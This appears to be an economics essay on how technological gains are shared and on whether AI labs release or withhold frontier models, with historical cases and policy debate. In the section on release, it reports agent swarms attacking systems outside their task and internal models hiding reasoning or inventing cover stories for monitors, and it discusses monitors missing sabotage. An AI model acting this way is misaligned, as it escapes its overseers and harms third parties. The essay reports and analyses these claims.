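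| Date | Typical source of light | Work needed for 1,000 lumen-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Stone Age | Wood fire | 58 hours |
| 1800 | Candle | 5.4 hours |
| 1900 | Electric filament bulb | 13 minutes |
| 1992 | Compact fluorescent bulb | 0.4 seconds |

Nearly all the improvement in lighting came after about 1800. In a radio interview carried by WFDD, Nordhaus says that light got only modestly better from Babylonian times until then.

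An hour of work bought about 45,000 times as much light in 1992 as in 1800, but cheaper lamps and fuel account for only part of this gain. In Nordhaus's figures, the price of 1,000 lumen-hours fell from about 40 cents to about an eighth of a cent, a factor of roughly 325. Hourly pay rose almost 140-fold, partly through inflation, and 325 times 140 is about 45,000. The measure therefore combines what people gained as users with what they gained as workers. It would show a much smaller gain from a technology that made a product cheaper but also cut wages.

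People mostly used the saving to buy more light. Spending on it stayed near 0.72% of national income for 300 years, according to research described in Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014). This allows a rough estimate of how much better off cheap light made a typical family. If the family always spends the same share s of its budget on a product, then

real income rises by a factor of (old price / new price)^s.

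With a share of 0.72% and a 45,000-fold fall in price, the factor is 45,000^0.0072, or 1.08, so the fall was worth about as much to the family as an 8% pay rise. The formula leaves out what better light did for factories, hospitals and streets, so the full benefit was larger. But a family can't become rich through a product that takes up less than 1% of its spending, however cheap it becomes.

### What households can get from AI

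More than a billion people, about one in eight, use AI. Anthropic reports that AI took two years to reach a level of adoption in the United States that the internet took about five years to reach. Like the mobile phone, AI had the advantage of working on devices and connections that people already had. People without a reliable internet connection don't have that advantage.

The newest household product is the personal AI agent. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had launched Dots in September for customers on more expensive plans, and on 2 December had opened them to people paying $20 a month. Meta has a rival agent called Muse. According to CNA, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada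 had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half. That is less than 3% of the two countries' population, and some of those people will have tried Muse only once.

| Kind of access | What it costs | What the household gets | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free account | Nothing, beyond a device and a connection | A chatbot for questions, advice and drafts | Limits on use, and usually not the strongest models |
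| Paid subscription | $20 a month for one that includes Dots | Stronger models, more use and an agent | The company can change the price or the terms |
| Model run at home | A graphics card or laptop costing thousands of dollars, plus electricity | An open-weight model with no fee for each use | About 8 to 12 months behind the best closed models, and harder to set up |

Only the third kind of access gives a household control of the model, but few families need that control enough to pay for the hardware.

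Nordhaus's measure converts a price into the hours of work needed to pay it. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is eight hours' work for someone who earns $30 an hour. Someone who earns $1 an hour would have to work 240 hours, or six full weeks, so free accounts matter most in poor countries.

Nobody has yet measured the value of AI as carefully as Nordhaus measured light. A lumen-hour is the same amount of light whether it comes from a candle or a bulb, but a thousand words from an AI model may save a family a lawyer's fee or be worth nothing. The budget formula shows how the gain would depend on the share of spending affected. If AI cut the price of services that take up 0.5% of a family's spending by 90%, the family would gain about 1%. If those services took up 20% of its spending, as health care, education and professional advice together might, it would gain about 58%.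 Chatbots can already give some of this advice, but most of what people pay for in a hospital or a school still requires staff and buildings.

### Engels' pause

In 1845, Friedrich Engels described the misery of English factory towns. Machines had greatly increased output by then, but he thought industrialists had taken the gains. The economic historian Robert Allen compared this account with modern estimates in *Engels' pause* (2009). He found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

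Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. In his model, a machine that makes workers more productive has the same effect as adding workers, and each extra "effective" worker needs equipment, housing and roads. The population was also growing fast. Capital became scarce, so its owners could charge more for it, and the rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the middle of the nineteenth.

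Britain could not get around the shortage by using more labour and less capital. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between them at about 0.2, which is very low. The formula in an earlier section, with effective workers in place of labour, shows how much this matters:

capital's income / labour's income = (capital per effective worker)^θ, where θ = (0.2 − 1) / 0.2 = −4.

If capital per effective worker falls by a fifth, the ratio of capital's share of national income to labour's rises by a factor of 0.8^(−4), or about 2.4. In Allen's data, capital's share rose from about 20% to 40% and labour's fell from about 60% to 50%, so the ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.8, also a factor of 2.4. Allen's own model is more flexible and includes land, so the close match is partly luck.

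Higher profits eventually ended the shortage. Workers on average saved nothing, so all investment came from landlords and capitalists. Allen estimated how much of their income they invested:

investment / national income = 0.138 × share of rents + 0.196 × share of profits.

With his figures for 1800, when rents were 18.3% of income and profits 25.9%, this gives an investment rate of 7.6%. By 1840 profits had risen to 38.5% and rents had fallen to 12.5%, which gives a rate of 9.3%. The extra investment built up the capital stock until it was growing as fast as the effective workforce, and from then on wages rose with output.

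When Allen ran the model without population growth, the pause disappeared, because there were fewer new workers to equip. But population growth can't explain the pause by itself, since the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising.

In Allen's account, more capital eventually helped workers because people were still needed to run the machines. If AI can replace people, which is the premise of the substitution argument in an earlier section, more capital would lower labour's share of income instead of restoring it, and an AI version of Engels' pause might not end on its own.

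### The argument about the wage figures

All of these figures depend on estimates of wages and prices from two centuries ago. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) used newer output data and found a smaller gap. Crafts also lists rival wage estimates, two of which are much more optimistic.

| Estimate, 1780 to 1840 | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
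| Allen | 46% | 12% |
| Crafts | 38% | 21% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | – | 35% |
| Clark | – | 46.5% |

If Gregory Clark is right about wages and Crafts is right about output, workers did better than the economy as a whole. Allen replies that some of Clark's price data are worse than the data they replaced, and that even Clark's figures show a milder pause. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the optimistic wage series. But even Crafts's figures show wages rising only about half as much as output per worker.

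The larger disagreement is over labour's share of income. A cotton worker spent wages mostly on food and rent, but the employer paid those wages by selling cloth, which was getting cheaper. Suppose the money wage and food prices stay the same while the price of cloth falls by 20%. The worker can buy no more food than before, but the employer has to sell 25% more cloth to pay the wage. Labour's share depends on the wage relative to the price of what workers make, so adjusting wages with a price index based on what workers bought gives the wrong answer.

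Using a price index for everything Britain produced, Crafts found that labour's share of income rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 59.2% in 1840, whereas in Allen's figures it had fallen to 49%. Profits also grew in Crafts's figures, from 17.2% of income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but at the expense of landlords, whose share fell from 21.8% to 8.5%.

Some of the gain from Britain's lead in machinery also went to users abroad. The price of British exports relative to imports fell by 44% between 1801 and 1840, so foreign families got cheap cotton while the people who made it saw little improvement in their pay.

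British workers' living standards therefore probably rose more slowly than output, but it is much less certain that capitalists took income from them. Crafts attributes the slow rise in living standards more to slow progress than to an unfair division of income. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830, and steam power contributed almost nothing to growth before 1830. If AI raises output much faster, the early Industrial Revolution may be a poor guide to how the gains will be shared.

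### Weavers, votes and new kinds of work

An average wage can rise while some people are ruined. When machines made yarn cheap in the late eighteenth century, Britain needed more people to weave it, and many former spinners took up handloom weaving at home. Crafts reports that the number of handloom weavers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. The power loom then mechanised weaving too, but this time no related trade needed the displaced workers. By 1850 only 43,000 handloom weavers were left.

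Handloom weavers' pay collapsed long before their numbers did. According to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers*, those in the cotton industry earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806 and less than 100 in 1820. Cheaper cloth did little to make up for the loss, because clothing was a small part of a working family's spending. Factories paid better, but many weavers stayed at their looms for years because factory work took away their control over when and how they worked.

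Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) argue in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that two things had to change before workers shared in the gains. One was the kind of technology. The power loom had mostly taken tasks away from workers, while railways and heavy industry created new ones, such as design, repair and clerical work. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution*, calls this creation of new tasks the "reinstatement effect", a term from Acemoglu's research with Pascual Restrepo.

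The other change was in who had power. Before 1832 less than 10% of British men could vote, and the law prevented workers from bargaining together. Employers agreed not to hire workers who had left another local factory. In 1819 cavalry charged a crowd of about 60,000 people demanding political reform in Manchester and killed up to 18. Parliament gave cities such as Manchester their own seats in 1832, passed a child labour law with factory inspections in 1833, and in the 1840s repealed the tariffs that kept bread expensive. Later in the century more men got the vote, and trade unions gained the right to negotiate wages.

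The dates fit only part of this argument. Real wages were growing steadily by the late 1830s or the 1840s, but the 1832 reform mainly helped middle-class voters. Most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867, and unions had no secure legal position until 1871. So votes and unions can't have started the rise in wages, although they may have made it larger and helped it last. Allen's model reproduces the timing without any political change.

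The argument is stronger for things that wages don't measure. Factories stopped employing very young children only after Parliament acted, and investment would not have supplied Manchester with clean water unless someone had decided to pay for it. Acemoglu and Johnson also stress that employers chose how to use the machines, and that they could have run factories with shorter hours and better conditions.

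### Pay and jobs since AI arrived

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

The figure alone is weak evidence about AI's effects, because labour's share had been falling, and income inequality rising, for decades before people used chatbots. Between 1981 and 2021, according to Knowable Magazine, income rose by 165% in the highest-earning group of American households and by 38% in the lowest. The labour share figure also leaves out people who work for themselves.

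Another problem is that gross income includes the money companies need to replace worn-out equipment. AI may raise this amount quickly because chips last only a few years. Suppose employees receive $52 of a $100 total. The next year the total rises to $105, and the extra $5 all goes to replacing old chips. Pay falls from 52% to 49.5% of the total, even though employees have lost nothing and owners have no more to spend. Measuring how much of the actual fall this explains would require a separate calculation that excludes replacement costs.

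Studies of young workers come closer to testing AI's effect because they can compare jobs that AI can do with jobs that it can't, but their results differ.

| Study, 2026 | Country | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August | United States | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers |
| Banque de France, October | France | Permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed jobs since late 2022, but there was no clear fall in the total number employed |
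| Statistics Canada, as Head Topics reported in November | Canada | No broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially; youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure |

The Canadian result shows why a comparison is necessary. If hiring of young people falls by 20% in exposed jobs and by 15% in other jobs, then

possible effect of AI = 20% − 15% = 5 percentage points.

Someone who looked only at exposed jobs would blame AI for all 20 points. Even the five points might have another cause. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when interest rates were rising sharply and technology companies were about to cut staff they had hired during the pandemic. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming, were in those companies.

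The comparison can also miss some of AI's effect. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a shop job that would have gone to someone else. Employment then falls among people whose work AI can't do, so the gap between the two groups understates the harm.

The American and French studies are consistent with AI reducing opportunities for beginners while most experienced workers keep their jobs. Interviewees at companies using Claude likewise described less hiring but few layoffs. None of the three studies shows that AI has lowered young people's overall employment. The studies cover about four years, whereas the power loom took more than a decade to ruin the handloom weavers.

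### Who owns the shares

A family whose pay grew more slowly than the economy would lose less if it owned some of the capital whose income was growing. About two-fifths of Americans own no shares, and most of the others hold them only through funds or retirement accounts. In the Federal Reserve's *Survey of Consumer Finances* for 2022, about 21% of families owned shares directly, and the typical holding among families with shares in any form was worth about $52,000.

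Share ownership is far more concentrated when measured by value. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* for 2024 show that the richest 10% of households owned nearly nine-tenths of shares and mutual funds, while the poorer half owned about 1%. These figures exclude most workplace pensions, which are spread across more people.

If AI added $10 trillion to the value of American shares, the poorer half of households, about 66 million, would gain $100 billion in total, or about $1,500 each. The richest tenth would gain about $8.7 trillion, or $660,000 each. A household in the poorer half could easily gain more than $1,500 from using AI, or lose far more if a member lost their job.

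### Alaska's dividend

A government can spread ownership by holding assets for everyone. Alaska has done this since 1976, when its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties, mostly from oil, into a permanent fund. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident, including children, an equal dividend each year. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, so a family of four received about $13,000 in 2022 and $4,000 in 2025.

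In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2018), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested the common expectation that the dividend would make Alaskans work less. They compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states, choosing weights so that the average matched Alaska's employment before the dividend began. After 1982, the share of people with jobs was no lower in Alaska than in this average, but the share working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher. Some people may have cut their hours, while others may have found work because Alaskans were spending their dividends in local shops.

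The dividend has also reduced poverty. Matthew Berman, an economist at the University of Alaska Anchorage, found in 2018 that it had a substantial effect among Indigenous people in rural areas, where paid work is scarce, but that the effect had weakened over time.

Alaska's experience is less useful for judging whether a dividend could replace wages, because the payments are far too small. The fund was worth more than $80 billion in 2025, or about $108,000 for each of the state's 740,000 people. It would need $1.2 million per person, about 11 times as much, to pay everyone $60,000 a year from a 5% return. Norway's much larger fund, at over $300,000 per person, would pay each person about $15,000 a year at the same return.

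Alaskans also receive only part of their fund's earnings as a dividend. The state now spends about 5% of the fund's value each year, or roughly $5,000 per resident, and in 2025 most of that paid for public services. Residents benefit from that spending too, since Alaska has no state income tax, but it doesn't give cash to people who need it.

The dividend was easy to cut. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for it, which reduced the payment to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend needed the legislature's annual approval, like other spending. Alaskans can still vote for politicians who promise a larger dividend, but they have to accept worse services, higher taxes or a smaller fund in return. Citizens who had lost their political influence, the risk described in the "intelligence curse" argument, would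 not have that choice.

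## Whether the holder of a lead withholds it or lets it spread

A company that builds an AI agent can sell it or keep it for its own work. Families can subscribe only if the company sells it. Selling a technology also gives rivals something to study and copy.

### What the holder gains and loses by selling

Suppose that a technology earns its holder v a month through the holder's own use, and that selling access would bring in another r a month in profit. If the holder keeps the technology to itself, its lead lasts T₁ months. If it sells, rivals learn faster and the lead lasts only T₂ months. Leaving aside what happens after rivals catch up, selling pays if

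(v + r) × T₂ > v × T₁, which means r / v > T₁ / T₂ − 1.

If secrecy would extend a lead from eight months to 12, the right-hand side is 0.5, so selling pays if it earns more than half as much as the holder's own use. A company whose own use is worth $100 million a month would sell if doing so earned a profit of more than $50 million a month. If its own use became worth $400 million a month, it would need more than $200 million a month from selling.

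For most products, v is close to zero. JVC could do little with its video recorders except sell them. An AI model that can do AI research, however, can help its owner build a better one. Serving customers also uses chips that the company could have used for research, so the company gives up more by selling AI than the formula implies. But secrecy lengthens a lead only if no rival is about to sell something as good, so a company in a close race may as well sell its model.

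The formula also leaves out the effects on everyone except the holder. Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, so when a company withholds a useful product, the public usually loses far more than the company does. A company that sells a dangerous product likewise bears only part of the harm. Governments have sometimes overruled the holder for these reasons. They may also want to block sales that their own companies find profitable. Davidson, writing for Forethought, thinks a country would have to do this to outgrow the rest of the world.

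### Patents that governments opened

Before the First World War, German companies dominated the synthetic dye industry and held many American patents. The United States seized these patents under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, and the Chemical Foundation, newly created, licensed several thousand of them to American firms. Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena, in *Compulsory Licensing* (2012), used the seizure to test whether access to a leader's patents helps followers invent. They sorted nearly 130,000 chemical patents into narrow technical fields and compared those where American firms received licences with the rest. Licensing raised patenting by American inventors by about 20%.

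The increase took several years to appear, probably because a patent leaves out much of what a chemist needs to know. DuPont, for example, still had to recruit German chemists to help it make dyes. Losing the patents does not seem to have discouraged the Germans from inventing. Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2017), in *Compulsory licensing and innovation*, found that German invention rose by 28% in the fields where Americans had received licences. But German companies could regard the wartime loss of their patents as a one-off. They might have cut their research if they had expected to lose every future patent too.

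The American government later opened the patents of an American company, AT&T, which controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of the local ones. Its Bell Laboratories had invented the transistor. In 1949 the government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. The Department of Defense lobbied against a break-up because it considered the company vital to national security. Under the 1956 settlement, or *consent decree*, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of other industries. This opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all those in force in the United States.

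Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, counted how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's and compared the count with citations to similar patents that Bell did not own. In its first five years, the decree raised citations to Bell's patents by 17%, or about 1,000 extra citations. The increase was 32% for start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% for large, old companies, which had probably found it easier to negotiate licences before the decree.

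The decree failed to open the market for telephone equipment, which was its main aim. Almost all the new inventions came in other industries, which used 58% of Bell's patents. In telecommunications, AT&T's operating companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A rival could now build a telephone with Bell's technology but had almost nobody to sell it to. In Teece's terms, AT&T had to share the invention but kept the complementary assets. The government broke up the company in 1984, and Watzinger and Schnitzer found in a later study that American patenting in telecommunications then rose by 19%.

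AT&T built less on its own patents after 1956, but others' gains were larger. The company was a regulated monopoly with a limited rate of return, so it had less to lose from free licensing than most companies would. It also could not sell products in the industries that gained most. An AI company that had to give its models to direct competitors might cut its research much more.

### Secret inventions and a blurred signal

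During the Second World War, the American patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 applications secret, many of them in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. These inventors could not describe their inventions to others or apply for patents abroad. The office lifted nearly all the orders at the end of the war. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, the economist Daniel Gross found that secrecy kept the technology out of public view but also delayed and reduced later inventions that built on it, and made it harder to bring products to market. Companies that had received orders shifted their patenting to other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960.

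The orders show that a government can withhold a technology for a few years if it controls the people who have the technology and they mostly share its aims. The orders don't show how much the secrecy delayed Germany or Japan, which were doing their own research on radar and other weapons. The harm from the secrecy outlasted the war, so it fell partly on people who might have bought the resulting products in peacetime.

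The American government let everyone use GPS, the satellite positioning system its armed forces built, but for years it deliberately added errors to the civilian signal. Under this policy, called *selective availability*, a civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres, while military receivers could decode a more accurate signal. During the Gulf War, the United States had to switch off the errors because it had too few military receivers and many of its soldiers were using civilian ones.

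Civilians also found a way around the policy. A radio station whose exact position is known can compare it with the position that GPS gives:

error = GPS position − true position.

The station broadcasts the error, and nearby receivers subtract it from their own readings. By the late 1990s the US Coast Guard was doing this for ships near the coast, so one part of the government was paying to correct an error that another part had introduced.

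On 1 May 2000, President Bill Clinton ordered the armed forces to stop degrading the GPS signal, and a typical receiver's error fell overnight from about 100 metres to about 20. By then the military had found ways to deny GPS to an enemy in one region without disrupting it elsewhere. *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System* (O'Connor et al., 2019) estimates that GPS had been worth about $1.4 trillion to American businesses and households since the 1980s, most of it after 2010. Only some of this benefit was due to Clinton's order, because smartphones did much to spread the use of GPS and correction stations already gave some users an accurate signal.

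Other powers still built their own systems after access to GPS improved. China launched the first satellite of its BeiDou system in October 2000, only months after Clinton's order, and the European Union went ahead with Galileo. Both could use GPS free of charge, but the United States could still switch it off. A follower that doesn't trust the leader to keep offering a technology may therefore build a substitute, even when the current terms are good.

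### One AI model in two versions

Since June 2026, Anthropic has similarly sold its strongest public models with fewer limits for some users than for others. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but an older, weaker model answers questions on certain topics, such as some kinds of hacking. Anthropic tuned these safeguards cautiously, so they also catch some harmless requests, but they took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos has some of the safeguards lifted, and Anthropic at first gave it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government.

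By November, more organisations could apply for access to Mythos, including those doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The price, which was the same for both versions, had fallen by a fifth since June, from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens.

Most households lose little from this arrangement, since few need help finding flaws in a bank's software. An independent security researcher whom Anthropic does not approve loses more. The safeguards mainly limit misuse. They do little to protect Anthropic's lead, because a rival can still collect Fable's answers on most subjects and train its own model on them.

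### Models that stay inside the companies

Households have no access to the strongest models. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. According to the sources, the companies have struggled to contain or control these models in internal tests. Employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

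The report does not say how many months ahead the internal models are. The proofs are good evidence that these models are much better at mathematics, but their lead could be smaller in the office work or customer service that most buyers need.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that the gap between internal and public models will grow. He starts from the point, made in the first section, that when progress is faster, the same delay produces a larger difference in capability.

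Patel also expects the delay to lengthen. Before releasing a model, a company has to build safeguards, deal with lawyers and cloud providers, and train the model for tasks such as designing slides, which don't help it improve AI. This work slows research. Releases may also become unpopular once AI can do whole white-collar jobs, and a company might avoid a public backlash by using its best models only internally.

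The benefits of a release would meanwhile shrink, because a company that expected to reach superintelligence first would care less about this year's sales. In the formula, v rises while r stays the same. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026. The letter also estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes into training, experiments or its own use of Claude.

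These figures are an investor's estimate, and high internal use does not prove that the company is withholding anything, since its staff may be using the same model as its customers. Anthropic still needs customers, because it made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 and could not pay for its chips for long without revenue or investors who expected it. If OpenAI released a better model while Anthropic kept its own private, Anthropic would lose sales without necessarily extending its lead. Patel's prediction is therefore most convincing for a company that is well ahead of its rivals or has enough money not to depend on sales.

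### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes requiring companies to wait before using a significantly more capable new frontier model internally to improve future ones. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could make it much longer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it.

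Amodei also wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. The law would also let the government block a company from selling a dangerous model or using it internally. He opposes a complete pause because he thinks that AI will bring great benefits, that companies can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

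Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait for itself. It has committed not to apply a frontier model to capabilities research "for the first 14 days after training", as quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Häggström, who wants companies to stop altogether, finds this hopelessly inadequate. Even if AI needed six more generations to reach a dangerous level, the waits would total only 84 days.

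The actual delay might be even shorter, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much later two milestones would arrive if, starting in January 2027, the rule applied to every model improvement.

| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
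|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants it to be longer.

Anthropic has also taken steps that nominally delayed its work for longer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company postponed training its next model from November to January and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. It had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

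### Patel's amendment

Amodei's waiting period does not require a company to release the model, so a company could wait 90 days and then use a secret model to build a better secret model. Patel would therefore forbid companies to use any model to build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days.

The rule would not force a company to release every model it trained. The company could take time to test a model before releasing it, and it could sell a version with safeguards, so Anthropic could use Mythos in its research once Fable had been on sale for long enough. Patel would even let public versions refuse requests for advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use them to speed up their own work.

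In AI research, no company could then get more than one generation ahead of what the public had. A company could still use a secret model for other purposes, such as trading shares or planning a lobbying campaign, unless the rule covered all internal use.

The rule would also help followers. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the closed models at its release. If rivals stayed that close, some of them might match a new model before its maker could use it to build the next one. Patel sees this as an advantage because he wants to prevent a single company from gaining too much power. But companies would have less reason to pay for the research, and a government that wanted to stay ahead of China might object even more strongly.

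Households would gain most clearly as users and citizens. They could try every model that a company used to build its next one, and judge for themselves how capable AI had become before voting on what to do about it. As workers, they might lose if better public models led employers to automate their jobs sooner.

### When a model may be too dangerous to release

The usual argument against release is that safeguards sometimes fail. If a safeguard fails with probability p each time someone tries to get around it, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is

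1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model's safeguards fail once in every million attempts at misuse, 1,000 attempts have about a 0.1% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten million attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once, and on average ten times. A model that can help make a biological weapon is therefore much more dangerous when a billion people can use it than when only a few hundred vetted researchers can, even if its safeguards are very good.

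Models may also do harm that nobody asked for. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that began this debate in September, describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them.

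Patel replies that a company that does not trust a model enough to release it to the public should not trust it to build the next model either. He argues that if the company's monitors cannot catch a model helping a customer make a weapon, they will not catch one sabotaging its successor's training.

This is a strong answer to the fear that a model will act on its own, and Anthropic partly agrees. Its spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." But it is a weaker answer to the fear of misuse. Even a perfectly obedient model that is safe in the hands of careful staff would become dangerous if millions of strangers could use it, because some of them would ask it for a weapon. Patel claims that a company has to solve all the problems of public release anyway before it lets a model build its successor, but it doesn't have to solve misuse by the public first.

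Also, 90 days of public release without trouble would be weaker evidence of safety than Patel hopes. AdamYedidia, who otherwise supports the amendment, doubts it would be strong evidence that a model was safe to use for building other models. Customers ask for recipes, code and advice, and few give a model the chance to tamper with another model's training.

### Export controls on chips

A government can also withhold what followers need to build and run the technology. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. Chips should be easier to control than the spinning machines Britain once tried to keep in the country, because a country that takes a chip apart still lacks the factory to make one.

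The American government has not settled on how much to withhold. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from freely selling even the H20 to China, though the company had designed that chip to comply with earlier limits. A few months later it allowed the sales in exchange for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. Selling the H200, which is a generation old, is a compromise between withholding the technology and letting it spread, since it brings in revenue but still withholds the newest chips.

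Amodei wants tighter export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei supports three bills. The MATCH bill would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking machines, AI Overwatch would let Congress block chip sales, and Chip Security would require checks on where exported chips end up.

There is some evidence that the controls have held China back. By Parrack's estimate, the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power, and the founder of DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The rough formula from an earlier section gives an idea of what this is worth in time. It put a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power just under six months behind. If the follower had a fifth instead, its lag would be

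ln(5 / 3) / ln(12) = 0.21 years, or about two and a half months.

If the controls account for the difference between a fifth and a tenth, they lengthen the lead by a little over three months. The formula rests partly on a guess, so the true figure could easily be half or double that. The controls also limit how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run, which may matter more to their customers than getting better models a few months later.

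There is also evidence that China is finding substitutes for restricted technology. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with an advanced processor that the Chinese company SMIC had made without the best Dutch chipmaking machines. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. The fall was partly China's choice, because its government had discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip after the United States allowed its sale. As with GPS, China did not want to depend on a supplier that could cut it off.

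The controls have also hurt American companies. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under various export controls. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits and employment fell. They often stopped selling even to Chinese customers that the controls did not cover.

Nobody can make the comparison that Watzinger and colleagues made for Bell, because there is no China without export controls to compare against. China had also been spending heavily on its own chip industry for years before 2022. Most likely, controls lengthen a lead at first, because a chip factory takes years to build, and shorten it later by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who cannot buy elsewhere. In that case, the controls are worth more to the United States if the most important advances in AI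 come soon.

Amodei wants to use the extra time to make AI safer. He argues that limiting China's access to chips would let the United States slow down, and he wants the two governments to cooperate on safety. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If China did not slow down too, a 60- to 90-day waiting period could shorten that lead by about two months by the time AI fully automated AI research. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any lead chip controls could provide, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China.
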